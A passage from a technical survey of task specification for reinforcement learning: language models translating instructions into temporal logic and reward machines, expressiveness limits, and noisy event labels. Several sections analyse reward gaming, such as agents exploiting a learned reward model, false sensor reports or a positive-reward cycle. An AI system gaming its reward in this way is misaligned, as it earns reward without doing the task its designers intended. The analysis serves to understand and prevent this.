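Getting the logic right is easier than identifying the events, at least for the 43 sentence patterns in the benchmark. A small network trained for the task got every formula right when the events were already marked. But the models often chose the wrong event, especially in the warehouse, which has 80 kinds of object.

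The success rates for the whole process are probably overstated. In the warehouse, the best model matched all the events in only 13 per cent of sentences, yet 46 per cent of the final formulas count as correct. The rates for the whole process are also almost identical to those from a weaker test, in which a formula only has to accept one good trace and reject one bad one. Suppose the instruction is that the robot must always be delivering the bench, idling or searching for a wine glass, and the translator writes "chair" for "bench". If the robot idles throughout the good trace and does none of the three in the bad one, the wrong formula passes the weaker test.

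Translators score lower when they are tested on meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a translator whose formulas were well-formed in 93.7 per cent of cases but equivalent to the intended formula in only 27.8 per cent. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with five examples in the prompt, reached about 15 per cent equivalence. Two earlier specialised tools, Lang2LTL and NL2TL, managed 2.1 and 6.8 per cent. Yet NL2TL got every formula right in English and colleagues' test with marked events, so a translator's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the translation the test leaves to it.

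Automatic checks catch few of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* reports that 86.2 per cent of its translator's outputs were well-formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true. Since at most 27.8 per cent had the right meaning, at least 58 per cent passed all three checks but had the wrong meaning.

Newer models may do better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from software documents. They had each model translate each requirement five times and judged the 450 formulas by hand. They conclude that general-purpose models without special training are becoming useful assistants for this work. However, the models did not have to match the events in their formulas to those of a particular environment, and this matching was the main difficulty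 in English and colleagues' tests.

One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n attempts are correct, it equals

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With one correct formula among five, pass@1 is 20 per cent, pass@3 is 60 per cent and pass@5 is 100 per cent. A high pass@5 is useful only if someone can recognise the correct formula. Agreement between attempts is an unreliable guide, because a model that makes the same mistake five times agrees with itself perfectly.

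Language models can also write reward machines directly. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o3 a list of events and an English description of each of four gridworld tasks, with five attempts per task. GPT-4o wrote a correct machine in every attempt at three of the tasks. It failed all five attempts at the fourth, which needs a machine with about 10 states and 18 transitions, but each machine it wrote had only one wrong transition. The newer o3 was correct in all 20 attempts. The descriptions were unusually precise, though, and specified when to give each reward and when to end the episode.

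Even a perfect translator reproduces mistakes in the description. For the task with the forbidden triangles, Li and colleagues' summary puts the blue object before the green one, but the description they gave the models puts green before blue, so a machine that is correct for one is wrong for the other.

### A reward machine with its own code

ARM-FM extends this idea to the whole specification. From a description of the task and an image of the environment, a language model writes a reward machine, Python code that detects the events, and a short instruction for each machine state. In one puzzle, DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a green square. The model wrote this machine:

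| State | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | has the key | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ | the door is open | u₂ | 0.3 |
| u₁ | no longer has the key | u₀ | −0.2 |
| u₂ | at the goal | end | 1 |

The prompt specifies intermediate rewards, few states, and events that describe the environment, not the agent's actions. A critic, also a language model, then checks for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that the agent could exploit. It either approves the machine or lists changes for the generator to make. The same procedure produces the code. For example, the code for "has the key" checks whether the agent is carrying an object of type "key". A human can replace the critic in any round.

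During training, the agent receives the machine's reward in addition to the environment's. The policy also receives an embedding of the instruction for the machine's current state. ARM-FM therefore combines translation with direct language conditioning, but the policy is given only a short instruction for the current stage. "Pick up a blue key" and "pick up a red key" have similar embeddings, so the policy can reuse what it learned for one on the other.

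The critic was not always enough. Creus Castanver and colleagues list the cases where a human stepped in:

| Task | Problem | Human correction |
|---|---|---|
| a puzzle with a locked door | the machine ignored the possibility of dropping the key | add a transition for it |
| finding a key in a row of rooms | too few intermediate rewards | reward progress such as entering a new room |
| moving objects with a robot arm | the agent grasped the object but did not move it to its destination | change the size of some rewards |

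In the robot-arm tasks, the events in the machine were appropriate, but the rewards led the agent to settle for a partial solution. This became apparent only from the trained agent's behaviour. Reading a specification before training may not reveal this kind of problem.

Creus Castanver and colleagues argue that the machine's rewards leave the best policy unchanged if no cycle of machine states has a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds anything the agent can collect without finishing. They state that all their machines meet the condition on cycles, but the robot-arm machine in the paper does not. It gives 0.2 for approaching the object and 0.4 for grasping it, then subtracts 0.4 and returns to its initial state if the arm lets go. An agent that repeats this cycle gains 0.2 per round. Without discounting, 15 rounds yield 3.0, more than the 2.9 for completing the task directly.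 A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would remove this gain.

The machine for a Minecraft-like game also contains an error. It should reward the agent for collecting wood, stone, iron and a diamond in that order, but it attaches all four rewards to the transition for the first stage. As written, the machine rewards only wood. The agent still learned the whole sequence, so the software may have looked up rewards by event alone, or the machine may be misprinted in the paper. A person can spot both errors in a few lines of text, but only by comparing the transitions with the rewards.

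### What ARM-FM's agents learned

Creus Castanver and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the reward machines for their main experiments and averaged the results over three training runs. On three long gridworld puzzles, the agent with a reward machine reached almost the maximum reward. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent and one with an added reward for curiosity both made no progress. In the Minecraft-like game, the agent with the machine consistently obtained the diamond, while the same learning algorithm without it made almost no progress. With the robot arm, the machine raised the success rate on most tasks.

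These comparisons show the benefit of having a reward machine at all, because the other agents had neither event detectors nor rewards for intermediate steps. None of them trained on a machine written by an expert, so it remains unclear how much performance a designer loses by letting a language model write the machine.

A test with up to ten tasks at once measured the effects of the rewards and the instructions separately. An agent with both kept a high success rate on all ten. An agent with only the rewards did worse because it could not observe which subgoal was active, just as an agent with a restraining bolt may be unable to observe the bolt's automaton state. An agent with only the instructions had a weak learning signal, and its performance fell quickly as the number of tasks grew. In another demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks carried out a third without further training,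 using a new machine whose subgoals resembled familiar ones.

Creus Castanver and colleagues compared several open language models by having them write machines and code for 1,000 tasks. Larger models wrote correct specifications more often, and Mistral-Small was better at writing machines than code. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, judged the specifications, so the scores depend on how well it detects errors. The judge is also from the same family as Qwen3-32B, one of the best performers.

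### Learning what the events mean

ARM-FM's code works because the simulator has a variable for the object the agent is carrying. A robot with a camera has no such variable. Ground-Compose-Reinforce, Li and colleagues' method, learns to recognise events from examples, in three steps:

1. A neural network trains on recorded trajectories in which every state has a label for each event, such as "the red box is lifted". The result is a learned labelling function.
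2. A person, or a language model, writes a reward machine over these events.
3. The agent practises in the environment. The learned function labels each new state, and the machine uses the labels to compute the reward, so the agent needs no reward from outside.

The recordings do not have to include the task itself. For their robot experiments, Li and colleagues operated a simulated arm by hand and recorded 350 trajectories of it opening drawers and moving boxes. They never deliberately handled more than one box in a recording, but one of the tasks was to pick up three boxes in order.

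An arm that moves at random almost never lifts a box, so labels alone are not enough for such tasks. The method also learns from the recordings how close each state is to making an event true or false. The gridworld has five events, so the method learns ten estimates, one for each event becoming true and one for it becoming false. Learning a separate estimate for every logical combination of the five events would take more than four billion estimates.

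The method combines the ten estimates with simple rules. It takes the larger of the two values for "red or triangle" and the smaller for "red and triangle". Suppose the nearest red object is two steps away and the nearest triangle is three. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.9 and 0.81, so the estimate for a red triangle is 0.81. But if the red object is a circle and the triangle is blue, the nearest red triangle may be ten steps away, with a true value of 0.39. Li and colleagues show that the "and" rule never underestimates the true value and the "or" rule never overestimates it.

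To estimate the value of being in environment state s and machine state u, the method considers every transition out of u. If the transition has condition φ, reward r and next state u′, its value is

V_φ(s) × (r + γv(u′))

Here V_φ(s) is the combined estimate for φ, and v(u′) is a rough value for the next machine state that ignores the agent's surroundings. The method uses the largest result as a potential for reward shaping. Unlike potentials computed from a reward machine alone, this one rises as the arm moves towards a box. Li and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping term because this worked much better in practice, so the usual guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy no longer applies.

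They compared the full method with a version without shaping and with a network that learned to predict the rewards of each whole task from the same recordings. Li and colleagues scored every agent with the true labels, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Best recorded trajectory | Full method | No shaping | Whole-task reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visit three triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0 |
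| repeat that sequence as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 | 0 |
| visit all six objects, ordered by colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0 |
| visit three colours in order, avoid triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| hold the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 | 0 |
| pick up three boxes in order | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| uncover the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 |

The full method learned to pick up three boxes without any successful examples. It also learned to avoid triangles almost perfectly, whereas the policy that imitated random actions did not follow this rule. Its weakest result was 0.61 for the green box, which sometimes starts in a closed drawer.

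In the robot tasks, the agent with the whole-task reward model earned high rewards according to its own model and almost none according to the true labels. It had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored as success. Dividing the task into events made recognition easier, because the model only had to recognise events such as a lifted box, which appeared often in the recordings, rather than a complete task, which appeared rarely or never.

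The method reduces the number of labels needed but not the amount of practice, and each robot task still took 15 to 20 million steps. A hand-written program labelled the recordings, so the experiments do not show how human labelling mistakes would affect the method. A person can read the reward machine before training, but the learned labelling function is a neural network, which they can test only on states whose correct labels they already know.

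## What each method can and cannot express

A translator can turn an instruction into a formula or a reward machine only if a suitable one exists. Some tasks have no LTLf formula, some have no finite reward machine, and some have no reward function of any kind.

Researchers use "expressiveness" for three properties of a specification language. The first is which sets of traces the language can single out, such as all traces in which the agent gets coffee before it reaches the office. The second is which rankings of policies it can produce. For example, a designer may accept a policy that breaks a vase in 2 per cent of episodes but reject one that does so in 10 per cent, and no single trace shows which of the two an agent follows. The third is how short its descriptions are, since one language may need a much longer description than another to single out the same traces.

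### Counting visits

Suppose each visit to cell A flips a light switch, and the light must end up as it started. The robot must then visit A an even number of times. A reward machine needs only two states for this, "even so far" and "odd so far". LDLf can also express this requirement, with a regular expression that repeats a pair of visits any number of times.

No LTLf formula can express the requirement that the robot visit A an even number of times. Traces in which the robot is at A at every step differ only in length. On these traces, the formula X a is false for a trace of one step and true for all longer ones, while X X a is false up to two steps and true from three. F, G and U can refer to later steps without a fixed limit, but every step has the same label. Once such a trace is longer than the formula's depth of nested temporal operators, adding steps no longer changes whether the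 formula is true, although each added step changes whether the number of visits is even.

This limit applies to a fixed set of events. If the labelling function also reports whether the light is off, the formula doesn't have to count, because the light's state already tracks the count. The formula G F off is then enough, since over a finite trace it means that the light is off at the last step.

### Counting without an upper bound

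A finite-state machine can count only up to a fixed number. Suppose a courier robot receives orders all day and must have made exactly as many deliveries as it received orders by closing time. If its reward machine has n states, then among the n + 1 traces with 0, 1, …, n orders, at least two must lead to the same state. If those two contain 3 and 7 orders, then after three deliveries the robot has finished in the first case but not in the second, yet the machine gives the same reward in both.

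*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a list of symbols in which the machine can read and change only the top one. Each transition depends on the machine's state, the event and the top symbol, and can add symbols or remove the top one. For the courier, the machine adds a symbol for each order and removes one for each delivery. If only the bottom marker is left at closing time, the number of deliveries equals the number of orders.

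In one of their examples, which requires more than a count, an agent must find a treasure in a maze and return to the exit along the same path. The machine adds each move to the stack on the way in, so on the way back the top symbol is always the move the agent must reverse next. These machines can express the deterministic context-free languages, which include nested structures such as matching brackets.

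Counting reward automata, which Bester and colleagues proposed in 2024, use counters instead of a stack. With one counter they are weaker than pushdown reward machines, but with two or more they can recognise anything that a Turing machine (the standard model of a general-purpose computer) can.

This extra power can make learning harder, because the policy may need the contents of the stack or the counters as part of its state. For paths of up to 20 moves in four directions, the stack can have about 1.5 trillion possible contents. In the maze, however, the policy needs only the top symbol, so there are five cases, including the empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a policy loses nothing by reading only the top k symbols if all situations that agree on those symbols have the same value and the same best actions. Such policies are also more compact than those that read a counting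 automaton's counters.

If episodes have a maximum length, a finite machine is enough in principle. A courier with 100 steps, where each order and each delivery takes one step, can complete at most 50 orders. Its machine needs 51 states to count the open orders, from 0 to 50, and one more for failure. But a finite machine for the maze would have to distinguish every possible path, so the stack makes a practical difference even in short episodes.

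### Tasks without an end

"Visit A infinitely often" makes sense only over infinite traces, where LTL expresses it as G F a. The omega-regular languages cover more than LTL does, since they include every set of infinite traces that a Büchi automaton can accept. For example, they include "A is true at every second step, whatever happens in between", which LTL cannot express because it cannot distinguish odd steps from even ones.

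A reward machine can also run forever, but the task it expresses then depends on how the learner adds up the rewards. Suppose a guard robot should keep returning to an entrance, and the machine gives it 1 for every step there. The robot can stand at the entrance for 50 steps until its battery dies, or pass the entrance on every tenth step and recharge in between. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, standing there has a return of about 9.95 and patrolling has a return of about 1.5, so the robot stands there until its battery dies.

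The long-run average reward per step avoids this mistake, because it is 0 for standing and 0.1 for patrolling. But *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that with a plain Markovian reward, even the average is not enough for every omega-regular task. In the three-cell corridor, for example, the agent must sometimes go left from the middle and sometimes right to visit both the coffee machine and the office infinitely often. Yet a finite MDP always has an optimal policy without memory or randomness, so for any reward function on cells and moves, at least one optimal policy always makes the same move from the middle and fails the task.

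A reward machine can record which end of the corridor the agent must visit next, but the designer still has to be careful about risk. If the machine gives a reward of 1 per visit, a plan with a 50 per cent chance of visiting at every step forever and a 50 per cent chance of never visiting has an average reward of 0.5, which beats the 0.1 of a plan that is certain to visit on every tenth step. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* presents a translation for every omega-regular task under which the policies with the best average reward also have the highest probability of success. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), the agent needs no memory beyond the machine's state to act optimally for such a reward. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines reward machines with omega-regular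 objectives, so that a designer can impose an omega-regular requirement and also give rewards of different sizes.

### What a filter can enforce

Shields and masks suit rules that something must never happen, because the agent breaks such a rule at a particular step and a filter can block the action that leads there. If the rule is instead that the agent must eventually deliver coffee, the agent hasn't broken it as long as it could still deliver the coffee later. A filter that blocks only violations would therefore let the agent wait forever.

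A shield can block actions that make delivery impossible, such as entering a room whose door locks behind the agent. If the task has a deadline, the shield can also enforce delivery, because "deliver within 20 steps" means the same as "never let step 20 pass without a delivery". It lets the agent wait until there is just enough time left to reach the office, then blocks every action except those on the shortest route.

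Filters can also enforce a type of rule that formulas over traces cannot express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". A trace does not record where the agent could have gone, so a formula over traces cannot check whether a way back existed. A shield's designer has a model of the environment and can use it to block every action that leads to a state from which the agent cannot return to the start.

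### Preferences that no Markovian reward fits

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied what a Markovian reward function, which depends only on the current transition, can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markovian reward function can express. One is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

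Their smallest examples have two states and two actions. As a household version of one, imagine a cleaning robot that alternates between a kitchen and a bathroom and starts in either with equal probability. In each room it uses a red or a blue cloth. For hygiene, it should use different cloths in the two rooms, but it doesn't matter which cloth goes where. Let K(red) be the total discounted reward from using the red cloth in the kitchen, B(red) the same for the bathroom, and so on. The robot's return is the sum of one K and one B, so the designer needs:

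- K(red) + B(blue) > K(red) + B(red), which means B(blue) > B(red);
- K(blue) + B(red) > K(blue) + B(blue), which means B(red) > B(blue).

Suppose an agent must alternate between red and blue cloths. The reward must favor blue after red and red after blue. If the state doesn't record the last cloth, these requirements contradict each other, so no Markovian reward works. A reward machine stores the last cloth and gives a reward of 1 whenever the next one differs. LTL can also express the rule, as G ((red → X blue) ∧ (blue → X red)).

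Another counterexample is less troubling because few designers would need the preference it describes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) explains that this preference ranks one policy above another when the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches.

Abel and colleagues also checked how common inexpressible tasks are. For each condition, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, some sets had no suitable reward function, and sets of very different policies were harder to express. Real tasks are not random sets, so these results don't show how often a designer would run into the problem. The program that checks for a suitable reward function runs in polynomial time and constructs one if it exists. But a task may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments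 and still have none that works in both, a problem that a formula over traces does not have.

These limits are partly due to a strict definition of "express". Skalse and Abate point out that a Markovian reward is enough if the designer only wants one deterministic policy to be optimal. For example, the reward could be 1 for each action the policy would choose and 0 for any other. They focus on the whole ranking of policies because training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, and the reward should still favour the better of the policies that the agent does find.

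### When a coin toss is best

Reward machines base rewards on the history, which removes many of these limits but not all. Suppose a robot has one cup of coffee left, and Anna and Ben both want it. Its owner would rather have the robot choose at random, with equal probability, than always favour Anna or always favour Ben. Let the designer assign any reward to a whole history, say x if Anna gets the coffee and y if Ben does. The expected return of choosing at random is

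½x + ½y

which cannot be larger than both x and y. At least one form of favouritism is therefore as good as the random choice, whatever rewards the designer picks.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) uses the same argument for a designer who dislikes random choices. It also considers a designer who wants an outcome to have a probability of at least one half but does not care how far above one half it is. All these preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Whether a designer should have such preferences is debatable, but fairness is an obvious reason to have them.

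The owner can avoid the problem by having the robot toss a real coin. If the labelling function outputs the result, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 only when the robot hands the cup to the winner. The designer can then reward "Anna gets the coffee after winning the toss" differently from "Anna gets the coffee without a toss", because they are different histories.

A constrained MDP can express the original preference directly because its limits apply to expected values. The designer can require that Anna and Ben each get the cup in at least 40 per cent of episodes. These limits allow choosing at random but rule out always favouring one person.

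### Reward machines, LTL and cost limits compared

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of specifying an objective. They considered policies that depend only on the current state and worked out, for every pair of methods, whether one can express all the policy rankings that the other can. Reward machines and LTL can each express rankings that the other cannot.

An LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so it can only divide traces into two groups. Suppose nothing in the environment is random, and the robot can deliver coffee in four steps, in eight steps or never. No single formula can rank all three outcomes. A reward machine with discounting can, and so can a restraining bolt that gives one reward for any delivery and another for delivery within five steps, with a formula for each.

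On the other hand, LTL can treat any lasting risk, however small, as unacceptable. Suppose a robot works beside a vase in an episode without end and breaks it with probability α at each step. If α is 0, the formula G ¬d is true with probability 1. If α is one in a million, the robot will still break the vase at some point, so the probability is 0. A discounted reward changes gradually instead. If a reward machine gives 1 for each step with the vase intact and γ = 0.9, the expected return is

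1 / (1 − 0.9(1 − α))

This is 10 for α = 0 and about 9.9 for α = 0.001. Subramani and colleagues prove that no reward machine can reproduce the formula's sudden drop. The drop is not always desirable, because the formula ranks a robot that breaks the vase after a million steps no higher than one that breaks it at once.

Skalse and Abate analyse constrained MDPs, which are not among the 17 formalisms, as a ranking of policies. Every policy that meets the constraint ranks above every policy that does not. Those that meet it are ranked by reward, and the others by how close they come to meeting it. A single Markovian reward can produce this ranking only in special cases, such as when every policy meets the constraint.

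The same is true of strictly ranked objectives such as Neufeld and colleagues' norms. The penalties they compute do not contradict this result, because those penalties only have to make the right policy optimal, not put all the other policies in the right order.

The closest formalism that Subramani and colleagues include can rank policies by any function of their expected returns under several reward functions. For policies without memory, it can express everything that reward machines and LTL can. But it may need a separate reward function for every possible transition, of which a grid with 100 cells and four actions has up to 40,000. Specifying or optimising that many reward functions may be infeasible.

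A constrained MDP with ordinary Markovian rewards and costs cannot express everything that a reward machine can. Suppose the cleaning robot picks a cloth at random in each room. For every Markovian reward or cost, this random policy's expected total is halfway between those of the two hygienic policies, which keep the cloths separate. The random policy therefore stays within any limit that both hygienic policies meet, and it earns at least as much as the worse of them. So no choice of Markovian rewards, costs and limits can make both hygienic policies better than the random one. A reward machine that gives 1 for each change of cloth can, because the random policy changes cloths only half the time.

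Limits are more useful when only deterministic policies are considered. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a list of Markovian rewards that characterises it. In the cloth example, it is enough to require that the robot use each colour at least half the time on average. A designer who wants both kinds of expressiveness can add a reward machine's state to the constrained MDP and define the costs on the combined states.

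### Short formulas and large machines

The reward machine for an LTLf formula can be doubly exponential in the formula's length, and according to Alechina and Logan, the product MDP grows in the same way.

An example shows where the two exponentials come from. Each parcel in a depot has a label with n marks, each of them present or absent, so there are 2ⁿ possible labels. The robot passes several parcels (event p) and ends at a desk (event e), where a customer shows a label. It succeeds if one of the parcels had the same label. With bᵢ for "mark i is present" and ↔ for "if and only if", the formula is

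F (p ∧ (b₁ ↔ F (e ∧ b₁)) ∧ … ∧ (bₙ ↔ F (e ∧ bₙ)))

Its length grows only in proportion to n. A nondeterministic automaton can guess which parcel will match and remember only that label, which takes about 2ⁿ states. A reward machine is deterministic, so it has to remember every label that has appeared, since the customer might show any of them. Each of the 2ⁿ labels has either appeared or not, so the machine needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. That is 256 states with three marks and about 4.3 billion with five.

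Most instructions are much less demanding than the parcel task. The machines for the office errands had only four and six states. With formula progression, as in LTL2Action, even the parcel task stays manageable for a while. The remaining formula gains one alternative for each new label the robot encounters, so after 20 parcels it lists at most 20 labels, but the policy has to interpret this longer formula.

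Past-looking formulas convert to automata with only a single exponential increase in size, but the machine for the parcel task still needs 2^(2ⁿ) states. A past-looking formula for the task must therefore have a length of roughly 2ⁿ or more, so the designer would in effect have to list the labels one by one.

### All the methods side by side

The table uses this section's examples to show what each method can express. "Regular" patterns are those that a finite automaton can recognise.

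| Method | Traces | Rankings of policies | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward | only what the current transition shows | can favour speed; cannot require different cloths in two rooms | one number per transition |
| reward machine | all regular patterns, such as an even number of visits; no unbounded counts | can require different cloths and favour speed; cannot prefer a random choice to both certain outcomes | up to doubly exponential in an LTLf formula |
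| pushdown reward machine | also unbounded matching counts and retraced paths | same limit on random choices | small machine, but the stack can greatly enlarge the policy |
| restraining bolt | LTLf patterns, or all regular patterns with LDLf | adds up rewards for several formulas; same limit on random choices | short formulas, but automata as large as for reward machines |
| LTL or omega-regular objective | also "infinitely often" | ranks by probability of success, so it cannot favour speed when all outcomes are certain | automaton up to doubly exponential in an LTL formula |
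| shield | "never" and deadlines; cannot bring about an open-ended "eventually" | separates allowed behaviour from blocked behaviour, without ranking what it allows | up to doubly exponential in the formula |
| pure-past mask | as for a shield, if the designer works out the safe actions | as for a shield | stores one truth value per part of each formula |
| constrained MDP | none, unless an automaton supplies part of the state | can limit averages and probabilities, and so prefer a random choice; cannot rank both hygienic policies above random cloths | one number per transition for each cost, and a limit |
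| formula as policy input | whatever the formula language covers | ranks by success and violation | one formula per task, plus the remaining formula or an automaton |
| English as policy input | no formal limit, but also no exact meaning | depends on what the training rewarded | usually one sentence |

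## When the events are misread

A reward machine that expresses the coffee errand exactly can still reward an agent that arrives without coffee, because the machine's transitions depend on labels. If the labelling function wrongly detects coffee, the machine moves to the "has coffee" state. In most of the experiments described so far, the labels were never wrong, but a robot's sensors and classifiers make mistakes.

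### How small errors add up

Suppose a detector falsely reports coffee at 1 per cent of steps, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. One is enough to spoil the episode, because the errand's machine has no transition from u₁ (has coffee) back to u₀ and so stays in the wrong state. The agent goes straight to the office, and the machine gives it a reward of 1 for a delivery that never happened.

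Missed events do less damage than false reports in this task. If the detector misses a real pickup, the machine stays in u₀ and the agent can enter the cell again. The difference is larger for decorations, because a false report of a broken decoration ends the episode. A false-report rate of 1 per cent per step would cut short 63 per cent of faultless 100-step episodes, whereas a 1 per cent miss rate would affect only one real breakage in a hundred.

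Counterfactual experiences (CRM) apply each label to every machine state, so a wrong label affects all the updates for that step. Filters that track events are also vulnerable to labelling errors. A mask that lets the agent into the office only after it has fetched coffee will also let it in after a false report that it has done so.

False reports can easily outnumber true ones when an event is rare. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of an office floor with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. Their sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, both in cells with coffee and in cells without. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell and the sensor reports coffee, Bayes' rule gives

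Pr(coffee | report) = (0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

Only one cell is the office, so a report from an equally good office sensor is correct with a probability of only 0.48. Parać and colleagues describe the sensors in their experiments by the probability that a report is correct, which makes the sensors sound worse than they are. At their noisiest level, 0.8, a coffee sensor on this map errs at only about 0.5 per cent of steps.

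*Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that existing reward-machine agents are brittle when labels are wrong. According to Parać and colleagues, wrong labels can make an agent skip a necessary subtask or pursue the wrong one.

### Errors that a second look cannot correct

If a sensor's errors are independent, the agent can check a report by taking a second reading. A second coffee report from the same cell raises the probability that coffee is there from 65 to 99.5 per cent.

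Checking does not help with a systematic error, which recurs whenever the agent returns to the same situation. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably distinguish gold from iron pyrite. For one cell that contains only pyrite, the robot's detector gives a 60 per cent probability of gold every time.

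Sometimes the agent's observations do not contain the relevant fact. Li and colleagues' driving agent must fetch a package and return home without running a red light. Its only camera faces forward, so when the agent reverses into the intersection, the light is not in the image and a better image classifier would not help the agent determine its colour.

### When a wrong label earns a reward

If a person or a simulator computes the reward from the true events, an agent that acts on a false report earns nothing and can learn to be more careful. But if the reward comes from the same faulty labels, the agent can also earn it through labelling errors.

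Suppose the errand takes 12 steps, but the detector also reports coffee at a poster of a cup, and the route past the poster to the office takes only four. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, for the real errand and 0.9³, about 0.73, for the route past the poster. Q-learning will settle on the route past the poster, and the training curve will show a high return even though the agent isn't fetching any coffee.

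An agent can exploit random errors too if the real task is long enough. If it stands in the office and waits for a false coffee report, which comes at 1 per cent of steps, its expected return is

0.01 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.083

This is more than it would earn from a real errand of 25 steps or longer.

In the Ground-Compose-Reinforce experiments, robot-arm agents did exploit errors in this way, although the errors were in a reward model for a whole task, not in an event detector. Agents with learned event detectors mostly did the real tasks, but another agent could still exploit a detector's mistakes.

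### A belief over machine states

An agent that is unsure of the machine's state can assign a probability to each possible state and use these probabilities, together called a belief, as an input to its policy. Li and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the machine's state from an unreliable detector.

The naive estimator picks the most likely label at each step and advances the machine as usual. When the robot digs in the pyrite cell with the 60 per cent estimate for gold, this method records that the robot has gold.

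Independent belief updating keeps the probabilities. If b(u) is the current probability of machine state u, and P(σ) is the detector's probability for the label σ, the new belief is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ), summed over all u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′

Suppose the robot digs in a cell where the detector gives a 0.3 probability of gold. The belief that it has gold rises from 0 to 0.3. If it digs there again, the belief becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after ten attempts it is 0.97. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so the correct probability is still 0.3.

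The formula can also go wrong when a sensor's errors are independent. Suppose the coffee sensor reports coffee and then, in the same cell, reports none. The two readings cancel out, so the probability of coffee should fall back to 2/108, or less than 2 per cent. But the belief in u₁ stays at 65 per cent, because the machine has no transition back to u₀.

Li and colleagues' third estimator, temporal dependency modelling, predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, usually with a recurrent neural network. The network can learn that a second reading of the same cell adds no information. In the small gold mine, Li and colleagues instead used a hand-written rule that updates the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. They show that when part of the environment is hidden, only this third approach can always produce the correct belief, even with the best possible detectors.

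They tested the estimators in the gold mine, the driving task, a kitchen with three chores, and a task where a simulated robot car must touch a pillar of a named colour. Outside the gold mine, the detectors were neural networks trained on 2,000 labelled episodes of random behaviour per environment. Averaged over eight runs, agents with temporal dependency modelling learned about as quickly and performed about as well as agents that received the true labels. Agents that relied on memory alone, without the machine's structure, made little progress in any of the four environments.

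The other two estimators worked well in some environments and led to strange behaviour in others:

| Environment | Naive estimator | Independent updating |
|---|---|---|
| gold mine | often digs up pyrite and heads straight for the depot | digs in the same cell again and again |
| driving | often reverses through a red light to save time | – |
| kitchen | – | often stays in the foyer and never enters the kitchen |

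In the kitchen task, each chore has a small chance of being done before the agent arrives. Independent updating counts that chance again at every step, so the agent's belief that the kitchen is clean rises while it waits in the foyer. Li and colleagues computed the training rewards from the true events, so these agents acted on wrong beliefs but never earned rewards from wrong labels.

Temporal dependency modelling requires more from the designer than the other methods. Its training data must include the true machine state at every step. The resulting network also works for only one machine, while a detector of individual events works for any machine that uses those events. In the driving and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues continued to train the detectors on data from the agents' own behaviour, so the results do not show that 2,000 episodes are enough. A pretrained model could reduce the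 labelling work for the other two estimators. In the driving task, GPT-4o recognised events from images almost as well as the specially trained detector, without training on the task.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

A designer who cannot write the machine can have a program infer it from recorded episodes and their outcomes. Wrong labels can make exact inference impossible. Suppose two episodes both produce the trace {c}, ∅, {o}, but the coffee report was false in one of them. That episode ends with a true reward of 0 and the other with 1, and no deterministic reward machine can output both for the same trace. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) also uses a coffee errand to show that wrong labels may leave no machine that fits the observed rewards.

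Prob-IRM, which the same group introduced in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), gets around this by allowing the machine to contradict some of the data. It has five steps:

1. For each step of an episode, the agent records the probability of each event, given what its sensors reported.
2. A program samples several possible traces from these probabilities. If a coffee report has a 0.8 probability of being correct, about four in five samples include the coffee.
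3. The program marks each sampled trace as a success, a failure or unfinished, according to how the episode really ended. Traces that come up more often get more weight.
4. A logic-programming system looks for the machine with the lowest score, which is the machine's length plus the weights of the traces it gets wrong. A trace that results from a rare sensor error has little weight, so ignoring it usually costs less than adding a transition for it.
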